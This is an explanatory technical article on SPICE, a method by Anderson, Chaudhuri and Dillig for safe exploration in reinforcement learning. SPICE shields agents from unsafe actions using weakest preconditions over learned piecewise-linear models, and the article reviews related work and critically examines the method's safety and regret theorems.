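# SPICE: Anderson, Chaudhuri and Dillig on safe exploration with weakest preconditions

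## The problem of staying safe while learning, and earlier methods

SPICE (Symbolic Preconditions for Constrained Exploration) is a method for keeping a robot, or any other system that learns by trial and error, out of dangerous situations while it trains. It learns a model of the environment from experience, works out which actions are safe for the next few steps according to that model, and replaces an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. The safety reasoning is symbolic, meaning that it uses algebra on explicit formulas rather than a neural network's estimates. Greg Anderson, the first author, developed SPICE at the University of Texas at Austin with Swarat Chaudhuri and Işıl Dillig as equal advisers, and the three presented it at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2023. In *Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions* (2022), they claimed that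 SPICE performs about as well as methods that judge safety with neural networks, while causing far fewer safety violations on average. A safety violation occurs when the system enters a state during training that the user has marked unsafe.

### Learning by trial and error

A robot moving across a flat floor has to reach a goal in the far corner without entering a forbidden region. In this example, the robot's state at each moment is four numbers, two for its position and two for its velocity, and its action is an acceleration in each direction. After each action, the environment moves to a new state and returns a reward, a number that is higher the better the robot is doing. The robot is the agent, meaning the learner, and the rule it uses to choose an action in each state is its policy, which is now usually a neural network. Reinforcement learning alternates between running the current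 policy to collect data and adjusting the policy to earn more reward.

A learning algorithm can do harm while it collects its data. Anderson's doctoral dissertation, *Neurosymbolic Approaches to Safe Machine Learning* (2023), describes a test task in which the forbidden region lies away from the direct route. Even an algorithm that ignores safety should end up with a safe path there, but it may enter the region many times before it finds one. This does no harm in a simulator, but it can in the physical world. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an industrial arm that learns to assemble a new product and could damage itself, the plant or the people working nearby. Safe exploration means keeping the chance of unsafe states low throughout training, not only at the end.

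The standard formal setting is a constrained Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function r, a rule that gives the probability of each next state after an action, a distribution of starting states, and a cost c. In SPICE's version the user marks a set U of unsafe states, and c(x) is 1 if the state x lies in U and 0 otherwise. The return of a policy π is the expected sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

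R(π) = E[Σ γⁱ r(xᵢ, uᵢ)]

Here xᵢ and uᵢ are the state and action at step i, and γ is a discount factor below 1. Training produces a sequence of policies π₀, π₁, …, πₙ. Given a bound δ, the goal is a sequence in which

πₙ maximises R(π), and P(x ∈ U) < δ for each of π₁, …, πₙ

where x is a state that the policy in question visits.

Read literally, the paper's definition bounds the share of visited states that are unsafe, so δ = 0.01 would still allow about one unsafe state in every hundred steps. The dissertation uses a stricter reading, in which a run ends at its first unsafe state and δ bounds the probability that a run ends that way. The dissertation also defines the goal as the best policy among the safe ones, while the paper's formula defines it as the best policy overall, which is unattainable if the highest return lies on a path through the forbidden region.

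The safety condition also starts at π₁, so it doesn't cover π₀. SPICE begins with a random policy and an empty dataset. Until the robot has moved, the algorithm has no information about how an acceleration affects the robot, so it can't tell safe actions from unsafe ones. An unprotected policy therefore collects the first batch of data. A method that guarantees safety from the first step needs another source of knowledge, such as a model written in advance.

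### Judging safety from experience

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), by Achiam and colleagues, limits the expected cost of a whole policy rather than checking each action. The user defines a cost, which for the robot might be one point for every time step inside the forbidden region, and sets a limit on its expected discounted total. At each update, the algorithm uses data from the current policy to estimate how a small change would affect reward and cost. It then makes the change that raises estimated reward the most while keeping the estimated cost under the limit. It also keeps the new policy close to the old one, because the estimates are accurate only for similar policies.

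Achiam and colleagues prove that the new policy's cost can exceed the limit by at most √(2s)·γε/(1−γ)², where s is the permitted size of the update and ε is the largest change in expected cost that the new policy's choices make in any state. With γ = 0.99, dividing by (1−γ)² multiplies the error by 10,000, so the bound is very loose, although the cost stayed much closer to the limit in their experiments. If an update exceeds the limit badly, a recovery step lowers the cost without considering the reward. A more basic problem for a robot that must not hit anything is that any limit above zero on average cost allows some collisions, and the algorithm learns their cost from collisions during training.

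A safety critic is a neural network that predicts whether a single action will lead to an unsafe state later. In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) trained a critic to overestimate this risk. Their training objective raises the predicted risk for actions that the current policy would choose and lowers it for actions already in the data, so that unfamiliar actions are rated as riskier. Before each step, the agent draws an action from its policy and executes it only if the predicted risk is below a threshold. Otherwise it draws again, up to 100 times, and if no action passes, it takes the one with the lowest predicted risk.

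This method needs little from the user, just a yes-or-no signal when something has gone wrong. But a network learns to recognise failure from examples of failure, and Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that learns purely online must fail a few times. Even with the permitted failure rate set to zero, they saw quite a few failures early in training, while the critic was still inaccurate. They proved that, if the permitted rate shrinks on a suitable schedule, the total number of failures grows only with the square root of the number of training steps. This is more reassuring for a long training run in a simulator than for someone with only one robot.

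Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, instead put a safety layer between the policy and the environment. The layer uses a learned linear estimate of how an action will change the safety cost at the next step, and corrects the action if the cost would be too high. In one of their tasks a spaceship flies along a corridor, and a video of training shows the corrections becoming rarer as the policy learns to avoid the walls. Bharadhwaj and colleagues list this method among those that are safe only after training has converged, which is a little hard to reconcile with the video, since the layer already corrects actions during training.

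The clearer weakness is that the layer checks only one step ahead. Suppose the robot's next position is x + 0.1v and its next velocity is v + 0.1a, where a is the acceleration it chooses now. The acceleration doesn't affect the robot's position until two steps later, so a check on the next position alone would give the same result for every action. Braking also takes time. If the acceleration cannot exceed 1, a robot moving at speed 1 needs ten steps and a distance of 0.55 to stop. Anderson and colleagues make the general objection that one-step methods assume a cost signal without much inertia.

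### Shields computed from a model

A shield checks each proposed action and replaces it if it may lead to an unsafe state. The safety layer fits that description, but classical shielding belongs to formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) start with an abstract model of the environment and a specification in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "the robot never enters the region". An algorithm then computes the shield from the model and the specification. The method does not depend on how the learner works, and in their tests shielded agents did at least as well as unshielded ones.

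*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea to environments with an element of chance. It uses model checking to calculate, for every action in every state of a model, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state if the agent behaves as safely as possible after that action. The shield blocks an action if its risk is too large a multiple of the lowest risk available. At a setting of 0.5, an action may carry at most twice the minimum risk. Jansen and colleagues tested the method on Pac-Man and simulated warehouse robots, and they note that the validity of the results depends only on the quality of the model.

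Alshiekh and colleagues say the main downside of their approach is that it needs an existing approximate model of which actions are unsafe. Exhaustive calculation in this form also needs a finite list of states and actions, which a robot with continuous positions and accelerations does not have.

### REVEL: proof during training

*Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (Anderson, Verma, Dillig and Chaudhuri, 2020) introduced REVEL, which extended formally verified shielding to continuous states and actions. REVEL is the direct predecessor of SPICE.

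REVEL starts from a worst-case model that the user writes by hand. Given a state and an action, the model returns a set of next states that must include every one possible in the real environment. To keep the proofs tractable, the model must be piecewise linear. Where the physics of a task involved a trigonometric function, the researchers bounded it above and below with linear functions.

The policy combines a neural network, which normally chooses the action, with a symbolic backup policy made of linear rules, each for its own part of the state space. It also uses an invariant, a set of states that contains every starting state and no unsafe state. If the robot is in this set and follows the backup policy, every next state that the worst-case model allows is also in the set. At each step, the program computes where the network's action could lead. If all the possible next states are in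 the invariant, the robot takes that action; otherwise, it takes the backup policy's action. The robot therefore stays in the invariant and never reaches an unsafe state.

This argument does not depend on what the neural network has learned. This matters because the leading verification tools of the time failed to verify any network from the researchers' tasks within half an hour.

Earlier shields stayed the same throughout training, and an over-cautious one can hold the learner back. REVEL improves its shield as it goes:

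- It trains a neural network to imitate the current backup policy.
- It improves that network by ordinary reinforcement learning. The backup policy and the invariant do not change during this stage, so the proof still holds.
- It searches for a new backup policy that imitates the improved behaviour as closely as possible and that it can still prove safe, which also yields a new invariant.

In one task, a forbidden box lay between the start and the goal. With a fixed shield, the robot's path bent visibly where the backup policy took over, while REVEL's robot went around the box smoothly. REVEL outperformed the fixed shield on four of ten tasks, two of them by a wide margin.

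In the dissertation, Anderson describes REVEL's policies as proven to have zero safety violations on all ten tasks. But the proof is about the hand-written model, so it applies to the real environment only if the model covers everything that can happen there. In the experiments, the proof also covered only a fixed number of time steps.

The proofs made training slow on most tasks. On eight of the ten, shield synthesis (the search for new backup policies and their invariants) took between 74% and 97% of the training time, with an average of 87%. In the worst case, a two-dimensional driving task with noise, the network updates took about 16 minutes and the shield updates about seven hours. The share was 8% or less on the other two tasks, a pendulum and an adaptive cruise control, which had relatively simple safety properties. The slow updates were the reviewers' main concern, according to the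 NeurIPS meta-review (2020), which recommended a borderline acceptance.

### The missing model

More computing time can help with slow proofs, but it cannot replace a missing model of the environment. Anderson and colleagues already listed the fixed worst-case model as a limitation in the REVEL paper, and the dissertation states that REVEL is impossible to apply without some such approximation of the environment.

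Standard shielding still has this problem. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) report that shielding is well studied in theory but little used in reinforcement learning. One reason was a lack of software connecting shield synthesis to the usual training tools, which their library, TempestPy, now provides. The other is that somebody has to write a faithful symbolic model, often in a specialist language that many practitioners do not know, and this "remains a formidable challenge". They generate such models automatically for a family of grid worlds, where the definition of the simulated world already contains the rules. Their current tool also works only for small state spaces.

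SPICE keeps the symbolic reasoning but replaces the hand-written model with one learned from the agent's own data, which predicts how actions change the agent's state. The user still has to specify the forbidden region. The model only needs to predict one step ahead, and it can be learned without examples of failure, which a safety critic needs. For example, a robot can learn how acceleration changes its velocity in the middle of an empty floor. SPICE then extends the one-step predictions several steps ahead by computing weakest preconditions, the least restrictive conditions on the coming actions that guarantee a safe result. Because a learned model can be wrong, SPICE aims for safety with high probability, whereas REVEL offers a proof.

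## How SPICE finds the nearest safe action

### Weakest preconditions

The weakest precondition comes from research on proving programs correct. Dijkstra defined it in *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs* (1975) as the necessary and sufficient condition on a program's starting state for the program to finish in a state that meets a given requirement. Earlier work by Tony Hoare used conditions that were only sufficient.

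Anderson and colleagues illustrate the idea with a program that adds one to its input x. If the result must be above 0, the weakest precondition is x > −1. The condition x > 5 also ensures a positive result, but it rules out harmless inputs such as 0. The condition x > −2 is too loose because it allows −1.5, which gives −0.5.

In SPICE, the "program" is the environment model. Its input is a state and an action, and its output is the next state. Since the prediction may be slightly wrong, SPICE works with a set of possible next states, f(x, u), rather than a single one. For a requirement φ on the next state, the weakest precondition ψ is a condition on the current state and action with two properties:

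- **Soundness:** if ψ holds, φ holds for every next state in f(x, u).
- **Permissiveness:** every other sound condition implies ψ, so ψ allows everything that any sound condition allows.

Soundness keeps the agent out of the forbidden region to the extent that the model is accurate. Permissiveness matters for learning because an agent gets no experience of actions that its shield needlessly forbids.

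Dijkstra also gave rules for computing weakest preconditions. If an instruction sets x to x + 1, the rule replaces every x in the requirement with x + 1, so "x > 0" becomes "x + 1 > 0". For two instructions in a row, the calculation starts with the second, whose weakest precondition becomes the requirement for the first. A robot's future steps form the same kind of sequence, so these rules can turn a requirement on its position five steps from now into a condition on its current state and its next five actions.

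### The learning loop

SPICE trains in a loop of four steps:

1. Run the policy in the real environment, with the shield checking every action.
2. Store each transition: the state, the action taken, the next state and the reward.
3. Refit the environment model to all the data collected so far.
4. Train the policy on simulated experience from the model.

Only the first round runs without the shield. In the main experiments, each cycle consisted of 10 real episodes (an episode is one attempt at the task) and 70 simulated ones, in which a collision does no harm.

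Without the shield, this loop is an existing method called model-based policy optimization. Anderson and colleagues trained the policy inside the model with Soft Actor-Critic, a standard algorithm that raises the expected reward while keeping the policy's choices varied. The environment model is simpler than a neural network. It is piecewise linear, meaning it consists of flat pieces joined at bends. The published code, *SPICE*, fits it with the regression package py-earth.

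SPICE uses the same model to train the policy and to shield it from unsafe actions. This reduces the need for real data, which is useful when every real episode carries some risk, but an error in the model can affect both training and safety. If the model overestimates how well a robot brakes, the policy learns to approach obstacles too fast, and the shield doesn't prevent it. New data should correct the model, but the robot may hit something first.

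SPICE looks further ahead by applying the one-step model again to its own prediction. Each recorded move is therefore one training example, however far ahead the shield looks.

### Turning the model into limits on actions

Anderson and colleagues treat an action as safe if at least one sequence of follow-up actions keeps the agent out of the forbidden region over the safety horizon, H, which was five steps in the main experiments. The shield therefore has to solve for actions that the policy has not chosen yet. With a horizon of five, the unknowns are the actions u₀ to u₄ and the states x₁ to x₅.

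Computing a weakest precondition through a complicated function, such as a neural network, is intractable. The shield first replaces the model with a linear formula centred on the current state and the proposed action:

next state = Ax + Bu + c + Δ

The matrices A and B describe how the next state depends on the current state and the action, and c is a constant. Δ is an unknown error whose components each lie between −ε and ε. The algorithm sets ε so that the model's prediction very probably falls within this band, as long as the agent stays close to the state and action at the centre.

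For example, suppose that air resistance reduces a car's speed v by 0.05v² at each step, so the model is v′ = v + 0.1a − 0.05v², where a is the acceleration. Near v = 1, the linear version is v′ = 0.9v + 0.1a + 0.05. Its error is only 0.002 at a speed of 1.2 but 0.05 at a speed of 2, so SPICE computes a new formula at every step. In *Robust Adaptive Multi-Step Predictive Shielding*, Ambadkar, Chudiwal and colleagues (2026), including Anderson, describe a successor that instead fits one linear model to the whole environment. For complicated systems, the successor first translates the state into a larger set of learned features in which a linear model works better.

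The shield next uses the linear formula to derive conditions on the actions. In the simplest case, the safe region is a single convex polyhedron, a shape with flat faces and no dents or holes, described by one linear inequality for each face. The shield starts by requiring that all the states x₁ to x₅ satisfy these inequalities. It then replaces x₅ with Ax₄ + Bu₄ + c + Δ, does the same for x₄, and continues back to the current state, x₀. Substituting a linear expression into a linear inequality gives another linear inequality, so the conditions stay easy to handle. Since x₀ is known, the only unknowns left are the five actions.

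Each substitution brings in another unknown error, and the shield gives it the worst possible value. If one face of the polyhedron has the inequality pᵀx + q ≤ 0, the worst error is +ε in every component where p is positive and −ε where it is negative. The requirement on the next state then becomes

pᵀ(Ax + Bu + c) + q + ε‖p‖₁ ≤ 0

where ‖p‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of p. The term ε‖p‖₁ is a safety margin, and it grows with every further step. Take the robot from the previous section, whose next position is x + 0.1v, and suppose that each prediction of position and velocity can be off by ε. The margin on its position is ε after one step and 6ε after five. Five position errors account for 5ε, and the rest is the drift that wrong velocities cause.

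When Ambadkar and colleagues removed such a margin from their own shield, safety violations continued throughout training, whatever the other settings.

Many action sequences may satisfy the inequalities. The shield picks one whose first action is as close as possible to the policy's proposal, u₀*:

minimise ‖u₀ − u₀*‖², subject to all the inequalities

This is a quadratic program, which minimises a squared quantity subject to linear constraints, and standard software solves it quickly. For a robot with two accelerations and a horizon of five, it has only ten unknowns. If the proposal already starts a safe sequence, the distance is zero and the shield returns it unchanged. If no sequence satisfies the inequalities, SPICE uses a simple backup controller.

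The later actions do not count towards the distance and only establish that a safe continuation exists. The agent carries out only u₀, and at the next step the shield starts again with a new state and a new proposed action. Model predictive control also plans a sequence of actions and executes only the first. But Ambadkar and colleagues point out that it picks actions for their performance and in effect replaces the policy, whereas a shield keeps the policy's action whenever it is safe.

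### A car near the speed limit

Anderson and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a car on a straight road. The speed limit is 1, the car is travelling at 0.9, and the safety horizon is two steps. The car's acceleration a changes its speed v as follows:

v′ = v + 0.1a + Δ, with Δ between −0.01 and 0.01

The requirement is v₁ ≤ 1 and v₂ ≤ 1. Writing v₂ in terms of v₁ gives

v₁ ≤ 1 and v₁ + 0.1a₁ + Δ₂ ≤ 1

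Writing v₁ in terms of the current speed, v₀, gives

v₀ + 0.1a₀ + Δ₁ ≤ 1 and v₀ + 0.1a₀ + 0.1a₁ + Δ₁ + Δ₂ ≤ 1

In the worst case, both errors are +0.01. With v₀ = 0.9, the conditions become

0.91 + 0.1a₀ ≤ 1 and 0.92 + 0.1a₀ + 0.1a₁ ≤ 1

or, more simply, a₀ ≤ 0.9 and a₀ + a₁ ≤ 0.8.

Suppose the policy proposes an acceleration of 1, which is too high. The paper and the dissertation both give 0.8 as the shield's answer, but a short calculation that appears in neither shows that this is correct only if the car cannot brake. If a₁ must be at least 0, then a₀ + a₁ ≤ 0.8 limits a₀ to 0.8. But if the car can brake, it can accelerate at 0.9 now and at −0.1 in the next step. This satisfies both conditions, and 0.9 is closer to the proposed 1. Even with the worst errors, the car's speed would be exactly 1 after each of the two steps.

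The paper's diagram shows the safe pairs of accelerations as a triangle, which fits a car whose accelerations can't be negative, but neither text says that braking is impossible. The quadratic program as written has no such limit, so it returns 0.9. Ambadkar and colleagues explicitly constrain actions to the permitted range in their version.

The discrepancy is small, but the range of later actions affects which first action is safe. A car with brakes can drive closer to the limit because it can slow down later. Without brakes, even the cautious choice of 0.8 could leave the next check with no solution. With the worst error, the car's speed after one step would be 0.99, and two more errors of 0.01 could then take it to 1.01 even if it coasted.

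### Safe regions with several parts

A speed limit leaves a single convex polyhedron of safe states, but an obstacle leaves a region with a hole in it, which is not convex. SPICE describes such a region as a union of convex polyhedra, which may overlap. The floor around a rectangular box, for example, is the union of four half-planes, one on each side of the box. Flat faces can approximate a curved boundary as closely as the user likes, but around a round pillar each extra face adds another half-plane to the union.

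In the paper's example, a robot moves on a plane and is safe if x ≥ 2 or y ≤ 1, so the forbidden region is the upper left. With a horizon of two, the exact requirement is

(x₁ ≥ 2 or y₁ ≤ 1) and (x₂ ≥ 2 or y₂ ≤ 1)

The paper and the dissertation misprint the second bracket as "x₁ ≥ 2 and y₂ ≤ 1", but the formulas that follow are correct.

This requirement lets the robot be in a different polyhedron at each step, so the number of combinations grows exponentially with the horizon. There are only four in this example. For the rectangular box with a horizon of five, there are 4⁵ = 1,024. SPICE avoids this by swapping "and" and "or":

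(x₁ ≥ 2 and x₂ ≥ 2) or (y₁ ≤ 1 and y₂ ≤ 1)

The robot must now stay in one polyhedron for the whole horizon, either to the right of x = 2 or below y = 1. The number of cases equals the number of polyhedra, so the box needs four cases instead of 1,024. This requirement is stricter than the exact one, so every plan that satisfies it is still safe.

If v and a are the robot's current velocity and proposed acceleration in each direction, stepping backwards through the model gives

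(x₀ + 0.1vˣ ≥ 2 and x₀ + 0.2vˣ + 0.01aˣ ≥ 2) or (y₀ + 0.1vʸ ≤ 1 and y₀ + 0.2vʸ + 0.01aʸ ≤ 1)

The acceleration appears only in the conditions on the second position, so the shield needs a horizon of at least two to influence the robot's position. Ambadkar and colleagues call a state a "trap" if it looks safe in the short term but inevitably leads to a violation. Their example is a pendulum that must not swing past a certain angle.

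SPICE solves one quadratic program for each polyhedron and picks the solution closest to the proposed action. Anderson and colleagues report that this is fast enough to produce the amount of data their learning algorithm needs.

The swap rejects some safe paths. Suppose the robot is at x = 1.85, y = 0.83 and is moving right and up at speed 1 in each direction. If it doesn't accelerate, its next two positions are (1.95, 0.93) and (2.05, 1.03). Both are safe, and so is the line between them, which passes just below the corner of the forbidden region. But the first position is safe only because y ≤ 1, and the second only because x ≥ 2. The quadratic program for x ≥ 2 has no solution, since the next position is at x = 1.95 whatever the robot does. The program for y ≤ 1 requires aʸ ≤ −3, so the shield brakes the upward motion hard when it didn't need to. If the robot's motors can't brake that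 hard, neither program has a solution.

A path that goes further below the corner does not have this problem. The two polyhedra overlap in the lower right, where x ≥ 2 and y ≤ 1 are both true. The robot can enter the overlap while it satisfies y ≤ 1, then turn upwards while it satisfies x ≥ 2. If the model is exact, a path with one position in the overlap passes a two-step check unchanged, and four consecutive positions are enough for a five-step check. Fewer may be enough, because the check only requires that some safe continuation exists, even if the robot takes a different one.

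Not all polyhedra overlap. Anderson and colleagues argue that, in practice, either they do or nobody could verify a safe path between them anyway:

- If the polyhedra are separate, any continuous path from one to the other crosses unsafe states.
- If they share a whole face, the user can add a third polyhedron that overlaps both. Its corners are the corners of the shared face and one point inside each of the original polyhedra. For the new shape to contain only safe states, the line between those two points must pass through the shared face, a condition that the paper leaves out.
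- If they meet only at a corner or an edge, the agent has to pass arbitrarily close to unsafe states, and the slightest noise could push it into them.

Overlaps also help with a smaller loss of precision. SPICE computes a weakest precondition for each polyhedron separately and joins the results with "or". The paper presents this as exactly equal to the weakest precondition of the whole union, but according to Dijkstra, the two are guaranteed to be equal only for deterministic programs, which have a single possible result for each input. SPICE's linear formula has an error band, so it allows many results. Suppose the safe region consists of x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0, so that every point on the line is safe. If the agent's predicted position is very close to 0, the error could put it on either side. The shield can't confirm either condition on its own, so it rejects an action that cannot cause harm.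 For a one-step check, this problem disappears if the two parts overlap by at least 2ε, the full width of the error band.

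## What the guarantees prove, and what they assume

The shield's calculation shows that an action is safe according to a linear approximation of a learned model. The agent's actual safety depends on how closely this approximation matches the real environment. Anderson and colleagues prove one theorem about safety and another about how much reward the agent loses compared with the best safe policy.

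### The safety theorem

Theorem 1 concerns an agent that starts in a safe state x₀ and follows any policy, with the shield checking every action. For each step i up to the safety horizon H,

P(xᵢ is safe) ≥ (1 − δ_M)ⁱ

where δ_M limits the chance that the real next state differs from the model's prediction by more than ε.

The proof starts with the case where no prediction is off by more than ε. The shield's inequalities allow for every error up to ε, so a sequence of actions that satisfies them keeps the agent safe throughout the horizon. The proof then allows for larger errors, which have at most a δ_M chance of occurring at each step, so the chance of completing i steps without one is at least (1 − δ_M)ⁱ. The argument doesn't depend on the policy, so it also applies to an untrained network.

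With δ_M = 0.01, the bound is 95% after five steps and falls to 13% when extended to a 200-step task. The theorem only covers steps up to the horizon, and the extension is valid only if the shield finds a solution at every step. The bound is pessimistic because it counts every large prediction error as a crash, even in the middle of an empty floor. Even so, a 95% bound over 200 steps would require large errors to occur less than once in 3,900 steps. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) points out that no such method can guarantee safety over an endless run if every step carries some chance of a large disturbance.

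Anderson and colleagues also give a formula for the model accuracy that a user needs in order to keep the risk below δ:

δ_M < 1 − (1 − δ)/exp(H − 1)

A short check, which neither the paper nor the dissertation contains, shows that this formula is wrong. For δ = 0.05 and H = 5, it would let the model err on 98% of steps. At that error rate, the theorem guarantees safety with a probability of less than two in a billion, not 95%. The formula also becomes more lenient as the horizon grows, although a longer horizon requires a more accurate model. Solving (1 − δ_M)ᴴ ≥ 1 − δ gives the correct condition:

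δ_M ≤ 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/H)

For the same numbers, the limit is about 1%. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) divides the permitted risk equally among the steps, which also gives 1% per step. The faulty formula reappears in the dissertation. It also appears, with exp(H) in place of exp(H − 1), in Wang and Zhu's *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning by Reachability Analysis over Learned Models*, which introduces VELM, a later method. The mistake doesn't affect the theorem or the experiments, because the algorithm never uses δ_M.

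### How accurate the model must be

The theorem assumes that the limit δ_M holds for every state and action, including those the agent has never tried. The only randomness in the theorem comes from the environment. If the environment is deterministic, the prediction for a given state and action is either within ε of the truth or not, so the assumption means that the model is never off by more than ε anywhere. Fitting a model to a robot's trips across a dry floor doesn't ensure that accuracy on a wet patch near the wall.

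Ambadkar and colleagues replace this assumption with one that a user can partly measure. They set aside N recorded transitions, compare the model's predictions with what happened, and choose ε so that, for example, 99% of the errors are smaller. They prove that the chance of a larger error on a new transition is then at most 1% plus a correction of roughly 1/(2N)^(1/3) for the limited sample. With 10,000 transitions, this bound is about 4.7%. Reducing the correction to 1% would take about half a million transitions.

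Adding up the risk over K steps gives a safety bound of 1 − Kδ, where δ is the risk per step. At 4.7% per step, the bound is 76% for five steps and drops to zero by the 22nd. Even this bound assumes that new transitions resemble the ones set aside. Learning makes that assumption less likely to hold, because each policy update can take the agent to unfamiliar states.

The linear formula must also be sound for every state that the agent could reach within the horizon, whatever actions it took. For example, suppose the car with air resistance from the previous section starts at speed 1 and can accelerate or brake at a rate of up to 2. After one step of full braking, the linear formula's error is 0.003. After four steps, the car has slowed to about 0.1, and the error is 0.04. An error band that covers all five predictions must therefore be about 13 times as wide as one that covers only the first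 two, and a wider band makes the shield reject more actions. Anderson and colleagues say the most important limitation of SPICE is that the formula is accurate only near the current state, which restricts how far ahead the shield can look.

The proof also has a gap. SPICE makes the band wide enough to contain the learned model's prediction, but the real next state may lie a further ε from that prediction. If the linear formula can differ from the model by 0.01 and the model can differ from reality by 0.01, the band needs a half-width of 0.02. This is easy to fix. Ambadkar and colleagues compare their linear model directly with real transitions, so one band covers the whole error. Wang and Zhu add the model's error to its predictions before checking safety, and their theorem then has the same form, (1 − δ_M)ᵗ after t steps.

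### States with no way out

The theorem in the main text of the SPICE paper requires only that the starting state is safe, which is not enough. Suppose a car is 1 m from a wall, approaching it at 10 m/s, and can brake at up to 5 m/s². Its state is safe because it hasn't hit anything yet, but it needs 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 m to stop. With a perfect model, the theorem would put its chance of staying safe at 100%, even though it will hit the wall in about a tenth of a second.

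The paper's appendix and Anderson's dissertation use a stronger condition, "realizable safety". A state has this property if there is a sequence of actions along which the shield's inequalities have a solution at every step of the horizon, and no such sequence exists for the car at 1 m.

But the shield might not choose that sequence, and the proof needs the inequalities to be feasible in the states the agent actually visits. Suppose the car starts 7.8 m from the wall, each step lasts a tenth of a second, and the horizon is five steps. If the car brakes hard at once, its first five checks are all feasible, so the starting state has realizable safety. But if the policy proposes to keep going at 10 m/s, the shield allows it four times, because each time the car could still start braking at the next step and avoid the wall for the rest of the five-step window. At the fifth check, the wall is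 3.8 m away and the car would travel 4.4 m in the next half second even under full braking, so the inequalities have no solution.

The car could not have stopped in time from 7.8 m, because it needed 10 m. A car that starts at 12 m could stop in time, but the same shield would let it keep its speed until it was too close to stop. Anderson acknowledges that SPICE can reach states from which no sequence of actions is safe.

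The missing property is recursive feasibility, which means that if the check has a solution now, it will have another after the agent acts. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) introduced model predictive shielding, which ensures this with a backup policy. The agent takes a proposed action only if the backup policy could still bring it to safety afterwards. For the car, the backup policy is full braking, and the shield would apply it before the remaining distance fell below 10 m.

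*Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues, 2024), which Dillig co-wrote, derives a guarantee without a time limit from this rule. The argument is the same as for REVEL, and here the invariant is the set of states from which the backup policy works. The method simulates the backup policy with known dynamics. Goodall learns the dynamics from data instead, but still assumes that the user provides a backup controller and a set of states in which it stays safe indefinitely. SPICE requires neither, which makes it easier to apply but leaves it without this protection.

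### What happened in the experiments

Anderson and colleagues tested several safety horizons on their ten tasks. A one-step horizon generally gave poor safety because the agent easily reached states with no safe action. On the obstacle task, where the forbidden region lies away from the direct route, violations fell steadily as the horizon grew.

On other tasks, including adaptive cruise control and a hill-climbing car, very long horizons led to more violations. Anderson and colleagues attribute this to prediction errors, which accumulate with every extra step. The safety margins grow until the inequalities have no solution, and SPICE then switches to a "simplistic backup controller". Unlike the backup policies in model predictive shielding, this controller is not proven safe and does not always keep the agent safe. The paper does not report how often SPICE used it. A horizon of five steps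 worked well on most tasks, so Anderson and colleagues used it throughout, although they note that tuning it for each task could give better results.

A fixed horizon thus has to be long enough to avoid dead ends and short enough to keep the inequalities feasible. The shield built by Ambadkar and colleagues uses the longest feasible horizon at each step. It found a solution at more than 98% of steps, and on two of their five tasks it never needed the backup policy. But they concede that their guarantee, like SPICE's, assumes feasibility at every step, which nobody can fully certify in practice. In an episode of 1,000 steps, a failure rate of 2% would mean 20 steps without a guarantee.

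Anderson's dissertation reports a more complete failure on a task from Safety Gym, a collection of simulated robot tasks with hazards. The task had more state variables than the others, and SPICE's simple model could not represent its dynamics accurately, so SPICE found no safe action from any starting state. Theorem 1 still holds in such a case, but it applies to no starting state because none has realizable safety.

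Ambadkar and colleagues also saw SPICE fail on four simulated walking and running tasks. When they replaced its linear model with their own learned-feature model, SPICE could train on two of them. This suggests the linear model was a large part of the problem, though not all of it.

### The performance theorem

Theorem 2 bounds the regret, which is the gap between the return of the best safe policy, π\*, and the average return of the shielded policies π₁ to π_T that SPICE produces over T rounds of training:

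R(π\*) − E[(1/T) Σ R(πᵢ)] = O(σ√(1/T + ε) + β + L_R ζ + ε_m + ε_π)

The O means that the bound holds up to a constant factor. The proof treats each round as two moves. Reinforcement learning first improves the neural policy without regard to safety, and the shield then projects the result back onto the set of safe policies. This scheme, known as mirror descent, comes with a standard regret bound, and most of the work lies in adding up the errors that SPICE introduces:

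- **σ√(1/T + ε):** σ measures the random noise in the estimated direction of improvement. Here ε is not the width of the error band but the error from using the shield's corrections in place of a safe policy trained to imitate the neural one.
- **β:** the systematic error from estimating that direction from a sample of experience.
- **L_R ζ:** ζ is the intervention rate, the share of steps at which the shield changes the policy's action, and L_R limits how sharply the return can change with the policy. If the shield often changes the action, the policy learns from behaviour that differs from its own.
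- **ε_m:** the difference between the learned model and the real environment.
- **ε_π:** the difference between the policy that collected the data and the policy in training.

Only the 1/T part is certain to vanish as training continues. If σ is 1 and ε is 0.01, the first term falls from 0.33 after ten rounds toward 0.1 as training continues indefinitely, and the other terms need not fall. The abstract's claim that SPICE "converges to the optimal safe policy under reasonable assumptions" follows only if all the other errors also go to zero.

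More samples should reduce β, and ε_π plausibly shrinks as the policy settles. But if the real dynamics are curved, a piecewise linear model with a limited number of pieces will always have some error. The intervention rate reaches zero only if the policy learns to propose safe actions by itself, which is unlikely if the reward favours a route through the forbidden region. Wang and Zhu measured a rate well above zero for SPICE on nine of their ten tasks.

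The hidden constants can also be large. One step of the proof bounds the difference between the returns in the model and in reality, and this bound divides the model error by (1 − γ)². With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, a model error of 0.001 allows a difference of about 20, when the highest possible return is 100.

The theorem measures model error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. If the model and the environment each give a single next state and those states differ at all, the divergence is infinite and the bound sets no limit. The theorem is therefore informative only if the model spreads its predictions over a range of outcomes.

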